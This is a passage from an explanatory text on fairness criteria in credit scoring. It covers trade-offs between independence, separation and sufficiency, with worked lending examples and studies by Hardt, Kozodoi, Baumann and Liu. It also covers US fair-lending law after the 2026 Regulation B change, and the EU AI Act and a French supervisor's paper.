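Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that breaks even at a repayment rate of 82 percent, so accepting someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as rejecting someone who would have repaid. They find the most profitable cutoffs under five rules, setting aside whether the law would allow a separate cutoff for each race.

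| Rule | How the lender sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of that group repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Separate cutoffs that give equal false negative rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two cutoffs for each group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
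| Independence | Separate cutoffs that give equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

If the score satisfied sufficiency, the first two rules would be the same, because the score at which 82 percent of borrowers repay would be the same in each group. The 0.7 percent difference is the lender's loss from ignoring the score's miscalibration by race. The loss is small, which fits the textbook's description of the groups' repayment curves as reasonably well aligned.

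Equal opportunity costs 7.2 percent of profit, less than a quarter of the cost of equal acceptance rates. In the two-group example, the cheapest way to equalize false negative rates cost 25 percent. Real scores are much finer-grained, so the lender can mostly change decisions about people near the cutoff. Also, about three-quarters of the people in the data were white, so lowering the cutoff for other groups affects relatively few loans.

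Equalized odds costs 19.8 percent, well over twice as much as equal opportunity. TransRisk predicted default more accurately for White people than for the other groups. Equal opportunity lets the lender use this extra accuracy to turn down White applicants who would default. Equalized odds also requires that defaulters in every group be equally likely to get loans, so the lender has to sort everyone as poorly as it sorts the group that is hardest to predict. The resulting policy is also more cautious, so creditworthy people in every group are slightly less likely to get a loan.

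These figures depend on the assumed break-even rate and on the definition of default. Someone who repays this lender but falls behind on another debt counts as a loss. Hardt and colleagues chose this broad definition because it makes differences between the rules easier to see, and they note that the chance of default on an individual new loan at a score of 620 was only about 2 percent. The sample consists of people with credit records, and a particular lender's applicants may be a very different mix.

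### An experiment on seven credit data sets

Kozodoi and colleagues used seven data sets to test eight methods for making credit scoring fairer, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. Some of the methods alter the training data, others change the training process, and the rest adjust the model's scores or decisions afterward. For each method, the researchers recorded the lender's profit and measures of independence, separation and sufficiency.

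Models trained with no fairness requirement had the best sufficiency on average, and sufficiency was only weakly correlated with profit (0.16). Improving separation by reducing the error-rate gap to below 0.2 cost about 4.9 percent of profit, while eliminating the gap cost more than 35 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost, and that methods that build fairness into training offer a good balance between fairness and profit.

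The steep rise in cost fits the arithmetic of the two-group example. Whether 0.2 is a reasonable level is more debatable. A lender could have a gap of 0.2 while rejecting 10 percent of creditworthy older applicants and 30 percent of creditworthy younger ones, three times the rate. Anyone who found that unacceptable would have to consider smaller gaps, which cost more.

The results may also be specific to age. The criteria conflict more as the difference in repayment rates grows, so equalizing error rates could cost more where repayment rates differ more than they do between these age groups. The experiment also compared existing methods, which do not necessarily find the most profitable way to reach a given gap. The lender might give up less profit with a better method.

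### Problems with the measures

The error-rate gap in this experiment is the index described earlier. Because the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, the index can also be written as

½ × |(TPR in B − TPR in A) + (FPR in B − FPR in A)|

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In other words, it averages two gaps in acceptance: the gap among people who would repay and the gap among people who would default. In the two-group example these are 33.3 and 32.7 percentage points, so the index is 0.33.

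Kozodoi and colleagues warn that the publisher's PDF swaps the group subscripts in the last term of one equation, apparently this one. With that mistake, the index for the two-group example would be 0.003, which would suggest nearly perfect separation even though the lender rejects B's creditworthy applicants almost four times as often as A's.

Even the correct version can be zero when both error rates differ between the groups, as an earlier example showed, and this affects the estimated cost of fairness. Suppose the lender in the two-group example randomly turns away 399 of A's 800 borrowers and changes nothing for B.

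| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 401 | 400 |
| False negative rate | 56.0% | 45.5% |
| False positive rate | 22.3% | 11.8% |

Both error rates are now about 10.5 percentage points higher for applicants in A, and the index is zero. The lender keeps 240 of its 360 units of profit, but it would make no profit if it equalized both error rates. A cost estimate based on the index can therefore be too low for a lender that must satisfy separation itself.

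The index also resembles the measure of independence, which is the gap in acceptance rates among all applicants. If both groups repay at rate p, the overall gap in acceptance is

p × (gap among people who would repay) + (1 − p) × (gap among people who would default)

The index combines the same two gaps but gives each a weight of one half. A method that makes a lender accept more people from one group usually raises acceptance among both the good and bad borrowers in that group, so the two measures move together. Their correlation in the experiment was 0.95. It was this high partly because of how the researchers defined the index, so it is weak evidence that a lender that equalizes error rates will also come close to equal acceptance rates. On the Federal Reserve's scores, the two requirements cost quite different amounts.

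The measure of sufficiency compares PPV at a cutoff and does not test calibration. One of the eight methods, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities. Fitting a separate curve for each group is a standard way to improve calibration within groups, but in the experiment it made the measure of sufficiency worse.

An earlier example shows how that can happen. Group A has 300 applicants with a 98 percent chance of repaying and 100 with a 90 percent chance. Group B has 100 applicants at 98 percent and 300 at 90 percent. Suppose the cutoff is 6/7 and the model wrongly gives B's 300 applicants at 90 percent a score of 0.85. The lender rejects them, so PPV is 96 percent in A and 98 percent in B. Calibration corrects their score to 0.90, the lender accepts them, and B's PPV falls to 92 percent. The gap in PPV doubles from two points to four, even though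 the scores are now right and 270 more creditworthy people in B have loans.

For the same reason, the finding that unconstrained models did best on sufficiency only indirectly supports the theory of unconstrained learning, because that theory doesn't predict equal PPV.

### What happens when a lender equalizes PPV

A lender with a perfectly calibrated score might still have to change its decisions if a regulator required predictive parity at the cutoff in use. In the earlier case, where the scores are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.5, a single cutoff of 0.7 gives a PPV of 90 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B.

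The lender cannot bring A's PPV down to 80 percent by relaxing A's cutoff, because 82 percent of A would repay even if it accepted everyone. It would have to reject some of A's best applicants, so raising B's cutoff is more practical. If the lender breaks even at a 70 percent repayment rate, its most profitable way to equalize PPV is to leave A's cutoff unchanged and accept only 133 people in B, which reduces its profit by about 7 percent. The last column shows the result of also equalizing the false omission rate while keeping PPV at 90 percent.

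| | Single cutoff | Equal PPV | Equal PPV and false omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, A | 800 | 800 | 752 |
| Accepted, B | 400 | 133 | 133 |
| PPV, A and B | 90%, 80% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| False omission rate, A and B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 58% | 58%, 58% |
| False negative rate, A | 12.2% | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| False negative rate, B | 48.4% | 80.6% | 80.6% |

To satisfy predictive parity, the lender has to reject four in five of the creditworthy applicants in group B. To equalize false omission rates as well, it rejects 48 randomly chosen applicants in group A whom it would otherwise accept, which does not help applicants in group B.

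*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) proves which decisions are most profitable under these requirements. A target PPV fixes the lender's average profit per loan, so if loans at that PPV are profitable, the lender wants to make as many as possible. In a group whose repayment rate is below the target, it starts with the best applicants and works down until their average repayment rate falls to the target. In a group whose repayment rate is above the target, it starts with the worst applicants and works up until their average rises to the target, which leaves the best applicants without loans.

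Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that earns seven units on a repaid loan and loses three on a default. Without a fairness rule, it lends to everyone with at least a 30 percent chance of repaying. In one population, two equal-sized groups have repayment rates of 39 and 60 percent, and the single cutoff gives PPVs of 51 and 63 percent. To equalize PPV at 60 percent, the bank raises the cutoff to 44 percent for the group that repays less often and lowers it to 8 percent for the other. The distributions in the example imply that the first group's false negative rate rises from about 16 to 39 percent, while the second group's falls from 3 percent to almost zero.

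The bank's choice changes if the group that repays more often is only a tenth the size of the other. Raising the larger group's cutoff is more expensive, so the bank raises it only to 0.37 and accepts a PPV of 56 percent. Because that PPV is below the small group's repayment rate, the bank lends to everyone in the small group except those with more than an 84 percent chance of repaying. The people it turns away from that group would repay about 90 percent of the time.

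Predictive parity does not always hurt the group with the lower repayment rate. When the two rates were 58 and 60 percent, the group with the lower rate had more applicants at the extremes and therefore a higher PPV at the single cutoff. Equalizing PPV lowered this group's cutoff to 0.27 and raised the other's to 0.33. But Baumann and colleagues expect the harm to be common in practice, because when groups have similarly shaped distributions, the one with the lower repayment rate tends to have the lower PPV too.

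Whether a score appears to satisfy predictive parity can also depend on the cutoff. On the COMPAS data, with reoffending as the positive outcome, Baumann and colleagues found PPVs of 92 percent for both white and nonwhite defendants at a cutoff of 0.85, but 42 and 50 percent, respectively, at a cutoff of 0.15. An auditor who tested only the first cutoff could wrongly conclude that the score satisfies predictive parity at every cutoff.

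Requiring both predictive values to be equal is more disruptive. Baumann and colleagues prove that, in every group but one, the most profitable policy then accepts some applicants while rejecting others from the same group who are more likely to repay. Their proof assumes that each group includes people at every level of risk. Benger and Ligett solve the problem for scores with a limited number of values, which are closer to what lenders use. Their method combines a cutoff with a lottery that ignores the score. The more often the lender uses the lottery, the closer PPV and the false omission rate both get to the group's overall repayment rate, so the lender can adjust the mixture until the groups match.

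On American credit scores, this adjustment reduced accuracy only slightly but changed error rates much more. The figures that Benger and Ligett report imply that requiring equal predictive values raised the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy people a lender would reject, from about 26 to 59 percent for Black people and from 5.5 to 7 percent for white people. Both rules are designed to make as few mistakes as possible, so the rates would be different for a lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan.

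Benger and Ligett also look for the decision rule with equal predictive values that departs least from separation. On the same data, this rule has a PPV of 93 percent and a false omission rate of 26 percent, and is almost as accurate. But it implies an even higher false negative rate for Black people, roughly two-thirds. The measure of departure from separation combines both error rates and weights each set of people in proportion to its size. Creditworthy Black people are only about 4 percent of this sample, so small improvements elsewhere can offset large errors among them.

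If a score is wrong by up to five percentage points for some people, the method can still leave PPV differing between groups by as much as ten points, although the difference was usually much smaller in simulations. With several groups, there may be no single pair of predictive values that is achievable for all of them.

### Effects on borrowers' later scores

Lending more to a group gives its members more chances to build a good credit record, but it also exposes more of them to default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this trade-off. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change in that person's credit score is

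Δ = c₊ × ρ + c₋ × (1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the change after a default. The change in a group's average score is the sum of these expected changes over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. People whom the lender rejects keep the same score.

The effect on the group depends on how many loans the lender makes. The first loans go to the group's safest members and raise its average score. Later loans raise it less and eventually lower it. Liu and colleagues call a policy actively harmful if the group's average score falls, and relatively harmful if the average rises by less than it would have if the lender had maximized profit.

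In the two-group example, suppose repaying a loan raises a person's score by 10 points. The table shows how group B's average score changes under three possible penalties for default.

| Points lost after a default | Single cutoff | B's false negative rate lowered to 12.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| 20 | +2.8 | +0.6 |
| 30 | +2.4 | −2.0 |

With a penalty of 10 points, the 439 extra loans have no effect on the average, because half of the borrowers gain 10 points and half lose 10. The loans are relatively harmful with a penalty of 20 points and actively harmful with 30. The finer score let the lender choose mostly applicants with a 70 percent chance of repaying. With that score and a 20-point penalty, B's average would rise by 2.75 points, almost as much as under the single cutoff.

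Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average score. Equal acceptance rates sometimes lower the average when equal true positive rates would not. Under a mild assumption, maximizing profit cannot lower it. For example, if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than borrowers need to gain on average, everyone who gets a loan can expect to benefit. Experiments with credit scores from 2003 were consistent with the theory.

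A fairness requirement that leads to more loans is less likely to cause harm if the lender underestimates how often a group repays, because the lender is then rejecting applicants it would approve if its estimates were accurate. This could apply to recent immigrants, whose risk American credit scores overstated. The scores understated the risk of Black borrowers, so additional loans to them would be riskier than the lender expected.

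That error also conflicts with the model's assumption of sufficiency, which is that people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group. Real scores satisfy this only approximately. The model also leaves out any harm from being rejected other than losing the chance to improve one's score. Liu and colleagues note that the lender's false negatives still matter, because a group whose creditworthy members are rejected more often will tend to fall further behind. But a rejected applicant who needs a car to get to work may also lose income, which an average credit score would not reflect.

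Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly for good effects on borrowers when the effects of loans are known. A lender could give up some profit to make more loans to a disadvantaged group, and stop when another loan would be more likely to damage the borrower's record than to improve it. In the two-group example with a 20-point penalty, borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The lender would accept B's 300 applicants at 0.7 on the finer score and none at 0.3. This would cost 330 units, lower B's false negative rate to 13.6 percent and raise the group's average score by 3.1 points, more than the single cutoff would.

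## What lending law and supervisors require

Most remedies for unequal error rates need a different cutoff for each group. A US lender could not lawfully use different cutoffs for Black and white applicants, or for women and men, and it could not use the group-aware model that repairs calibration for those groups either. US law restricts the information a lender may use, and parts of it limit how much approval rates may differ between groups without a good reason. But neither federal lending law nor the European Union's AI Act requires a score to satisfy sufficiency or a lender to equalize its error rates.

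### The ban on using race or sex

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in all types of credit. It originally covered sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of consumer credit rights. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to mortgages and other housing finance. It prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, according to the US housing department (HUD, 2026).

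A lender that bases a decision on one of these characteristics commits disparate treatment, even if it is not hostile to the group and judges the group's risk correctly. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements ECOA, generally forbids creditors to consider a prohibited characteristic in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. This rules out the aware model, however accurate it is, and separate cutoffs for different groups. If a lender accepts applicants from group B at a score of 0.7 but rejects applicants from group A at the same score, it rejects them because of their group.

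Age is the only prohibited characteristic that a credit scoring system may use as a variable. The commentary in the CFPB's 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, allows a statistically sound system to use age as a predictor, provided that it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender could therefore add age to correct a score that underestimated the creditworthiness of older applicants, but could not add sex to correct one that did the same for women.

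The same commentary contains Regulation B's closest equivalent to a calibration requirement. A lender that wants its system to qualify as statistically sound must revalidate it periodically, for example by checking the delinquency rate in each score interval. This check pools all borrowers, so a score that is miscalibrated within groups could still pass.

Until 2026, a for-profit lender could also set up a special purpose credit program for people who would probably not get credit on its usual terms, and limit it to members of one group. This was about as close as a lender could lawfully come to setting a more lenient cutoff for that group. The CFPB now forbids for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. The ban does not cover programs run by nonprofits or authorized by federal or state law.

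### Disparate impact and the creditworthiness defense

A lender that never considers race can still face a claim of disparate impact, at least under some laws. Coots and colleagues describe how such a claim proceeds. The plaintiff identifies a specific policy that produces a statistically significant disparity between groups. The lender must then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and assessing creditworthiness is the only purpose courts have accepted as justifying unequal lending outcomes. In 1997 a federal court in Illinois required a "manifest relationship" between the lender's practice and creditworthiness. In 2008 a court in Massachusetts refused to let a mortgage lender explain racial differences in loan terms by "market forces". Even if the lender justifies its policy, the plaintiff can traditionally still win by showing that another policy would serve the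 same purpose with less disparity.

Auditors often measure the disparity with an adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's acceptance rate by another's. A common benchmark is the four-fifths rule from federal hiring guidelines, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule has gradually spread to other fields, including finance, according to *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026).

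In the two-group example, the lender accepts 40 percent of group B and 80 percent of group A, so the ratio is 0.50. With equal error rates it would be 0.91. When approval rates are high, the ratio can also pass despite a large gap in rejection rates. If a lender accepts 96 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, the ratio is a passing 0.83, but the lender rejects the second group's applicants five times as often.

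| Legal concept | What it examines | Closest statistical criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Whether the lender used a protected characteristic | None, since it concerns inputs; a blind model complies |
| Adverse impact ratio | Whether acceptance rates differ | Independence |
| Creditworthiness defense | Whether risk justifies the difference | Sufficiency, loosely |

The last resemblance is loose because a score can be clearly related to repayment without being calibrated within groups. VantageScore separates good borrowers from bad ones well even though people of different races with the same score repay at different rates. The search for an alternative also catches a kind of discrimination that a calibration test misses. The bank that scored people by ZIP code alone could defend its calibrated score as related to repayment, but a plaintiff could point out that individual credit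 records would predict better and exclude fewer Black applicants.

Nothing in the table resembles separation. A disparate-impact claim starts with the applicants, and neither the ratio nor the defense compares groups among those who would have repaid. A plaintiff making that comparison would also need repayment outcomes for applicants who never got a loan.

The legal tests can conflict with calibration. On the online platform that Coots and colleagues audited, a race-aware model would have been calibrated for Black borrowers. But adopting it would have been disparate treatment, and it would have lowered the adverse impact ratio by approving fewer Black applicants.

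### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can sometimes reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by group. Several models may predict repayment about equally well but lead the lender to accept different applicants, because they use different variables or weigh them differently. The lender can train many models, compare their accuracy and their effects on each group, and use the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform well enough.

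Suppose the lender in the two-group example currently relies on length of credit history and finds a second model that relies more on rent payments. In group A, the second model gives 700 people a score of 0.9, 250 a score of 0.7 and 50 a score of 0.3. In group B, it gives 500 people a score of 0.9, 150 a score of 0.7 and 350 a score of 0.3. The scores are calibrated within both groups, and the lender keeps its single cutoff of 6/7.

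| | Current model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, A and B | 800, 400 | 700, 500 |
| PPV, A and B | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| Defaults | 120 | 120 |
| Profit | 360 | 360 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| False negative rate, A | 12.2% | 23.2% |
| False negative rate, B | 45.5% | 31.8% |

The gap in false negative rates falls from 33 percentage points to less than nine, at no cost to the lender. Group A receives 100 fewer loans and group B 100 more. The lender wrongly rejects 400 people in total under either model, so the search only changes how those rejections are divided between the groups.

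Better data can reduce the disparity more. In the earlier case where new data let the lender accept 300 more good risks in group B, the ratio would be 0.875, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. But a search is not certain to find either kind of improvement, and the disparity will persist if every accurate model identifies fewer good risks in B.

The lender needs some information about race or sex to compare the models, even if none of them uses it. Federal law requires lenders to ask for this information on mortgage applications, but they generally may not collect it for other loans. For those loans, they would have to rely on estimates like those in the audit by Coots and colleagues, and errors in the estimates could lead them to choose the wrong model.

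The search is also open to a legal objection. The CFPB worries that fear of disparate-impact liability leads creditors to consider protected characteristics when designing policies, which is contrary to ECOA's purpose. Its new commentary prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if a lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. A rejected applicant from group A might argue that the lender did this by choosing the second model for its effect on B. The lender could answer that rent payments predict repayment and that it applies the same model and cutoff to everyone. This defense is stronger if the new variable is useful in its own right than if the lender added it only to identify members of B.

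### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Regulation B began referring to disparate impact in 1977, under the name "effects test". In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed removing the test from Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal without substantive change on April 22, 2026. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test.

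The CFPB's main argument is about the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. ECOA forbids a creditor to discriminate "on the basis of" a characteristic, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination only. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional reports rather than the text. In one of those reports, from 1976, a Senate committee told courts and agencies they were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices.

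Opponents have a good counterexample in the Fair Housing Act. Its section on mortgage lending, like ECOA, has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the section covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court explained this point only briefly and relied on an older case about school funding, in which a neighboring phrase in the statute referred explicitly to disproportionate results. ECOA has no such phrase. Opponents also point out that ECOA requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional.

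Courts will decide whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, since they no longer have to accept an agency's reading of a statute. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. According to comments that the CFPB summarizes, the Ninth Circuit has held that ECOA allows such claims, and two other federal appeals courts have assumed so without deciding.

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) filed the first in Washington in May, together with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21, 2026. The two sides are due to exchange written arguments until January 12, 2027. *Consumer Finance Monitor* predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority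 may well side with the bureau.

The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second lawsuit on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The suit also challenges the new limits on special purpose credit programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

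### What remains of disparate impact

Other federal agencies have stopped using disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed it from its examinations in 2025. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

Mortgage applicants keep more protection than other borrowers because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interprets the Fair Housing Act itself. HUD proposed changes to its disparate-impact regulations in January 2026, but regulations cannot overturn that decision. Applicants for car or personal loans have to rely on the unsettled reading of ECOA or on state law.

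States can also bring cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact, and that it had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college.

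A college's default rate, like a ZIP code, may help predict repayment, but it assigns the same average to good and bad borrowers from the same college. The attorney general's case did not depend on whether the resulting score was calibrated by race or on a comparison of false negative rates. The settlement required the company to test its models and manage their risks.

Lenders that operate in several states or make mortgages therefore still have reasons to measure the effects of their models. Several industry groups that supported the new federal rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race for this purpose.

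### Credit scoring under the AI Act

European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is explicitly based on a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts some people at a particular disadvantage. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, and a company can defend such a practice by showing that it has an objective and proportionate justification.

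Accuracy is not always a defense to direct discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out sex-based insurance pricing, even where statistics showed that women and men had different risks. Chhun and colleagues describe how the European Commission applied the ruling to proxies. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine because engine size is related to risk, although men tend to drive more powerful cars. But it may not charge tall drivers more, because height is related to risk only through its correlation with sex. A European insurer that wanted to use sex to improve a model's calibration would face a legal obstacle much like the one in American lending.

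The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not systems that detect financial fraud. Article 10 requires that training, validation and test data be examined for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and that appropriate measures be taken to detect, prevent and reduce them. Chhun and colleagues argue that in practice this must include examining the system's outputs, because data can harm applicants only through the resulting decisions. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organization that develops the system, which can be a bank that builds its own model.

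The Act does not specify how to measure bias. A provider could examine acceptance rates, error rates or calibration, and the article does not rank them. European standards bodies are writing more detailed requirements, but Chhun and colleagues report that the work is behind schedule and unlikely to deal with problems specific to finance.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for credit scoring apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. If that postponement has taken effect, lenders do not yet have to comply.

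Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive and generally forbids organizations to process. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so a lender can test for bias by sex or age more easily. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The provider must limit reuse and access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymization, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. This exception lets a provider measure calibration or error rates by ethnic group, but it does not authorize a lender to set a different cutoff for each group.

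### The French supervisor's discussion paper

Chhun and colleagues work for the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers. Their July 2026 paper does not state the ACPR's official position. It follows 2025 workshops where firms asked supervisors for clearer guidance on fairness.

They think that leaving sensitive variables out of a model no longer prevents discrimination, because AI models can infer them. They recommend comparing groups because a requirement to treat similar individuals alike is attractive in theory but very hard to apply. They associate independence with equal outcomes, separation with equal error rates and sufficiency with equally reliable decisions. They describe the choice among the three as a compromise between fairness, performance and inclusion. They do not think supervisors can standardize this choice entirely. They recommend that a firm choose according to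 its purpose and data, document its reasons, and involve senior management as well as model developers.

EU law gives lenders reasons to care about both false positives and false negatives. Chhun and colleagues point out that consumer credit rules mainly protect people from loans they cannot repay, which are false positives here. The AI Act puts more emphasis on false negatives, the creditworthy people whom lenders wrongly exclude. Equal false negative rates would address only this wrongful exclusion.

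The paper also distinguishes disparity, bias and discrimination. A disparity is any systematic difference between groups, a bias is a departure from a chosen standard, and discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable in its context. In the two-group example, the 40-point difference in acceptance rates is a disparity. An auditor would find no bias if the standard were calibration, but a large bias if it were equal false negative rates. Neither finding alone would establish discrimination.

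Chhun and colleagues suggest finding the source of a disparity by comparing the gap in a model's outputs with the gap in a reference variable, such as actual defaults. If the gap in outputs is larger, the model has amplified the disparity, and the firm should look at how it trains the model or adjust the results. If the gaps are similar, the firm should look first at its data.

An auditor's conclusion can depend on whether the audit examines scores or decisions. In the two-group example, average scores and repayment rates both differ by 16 percentage points between the groups, so an auditor who examined the scores would conclude that the model had only passed on an existing difference. An auditor who examined the decisions would conclude that the lender had amplified that difference, because acceptance rates differ by 40 points.
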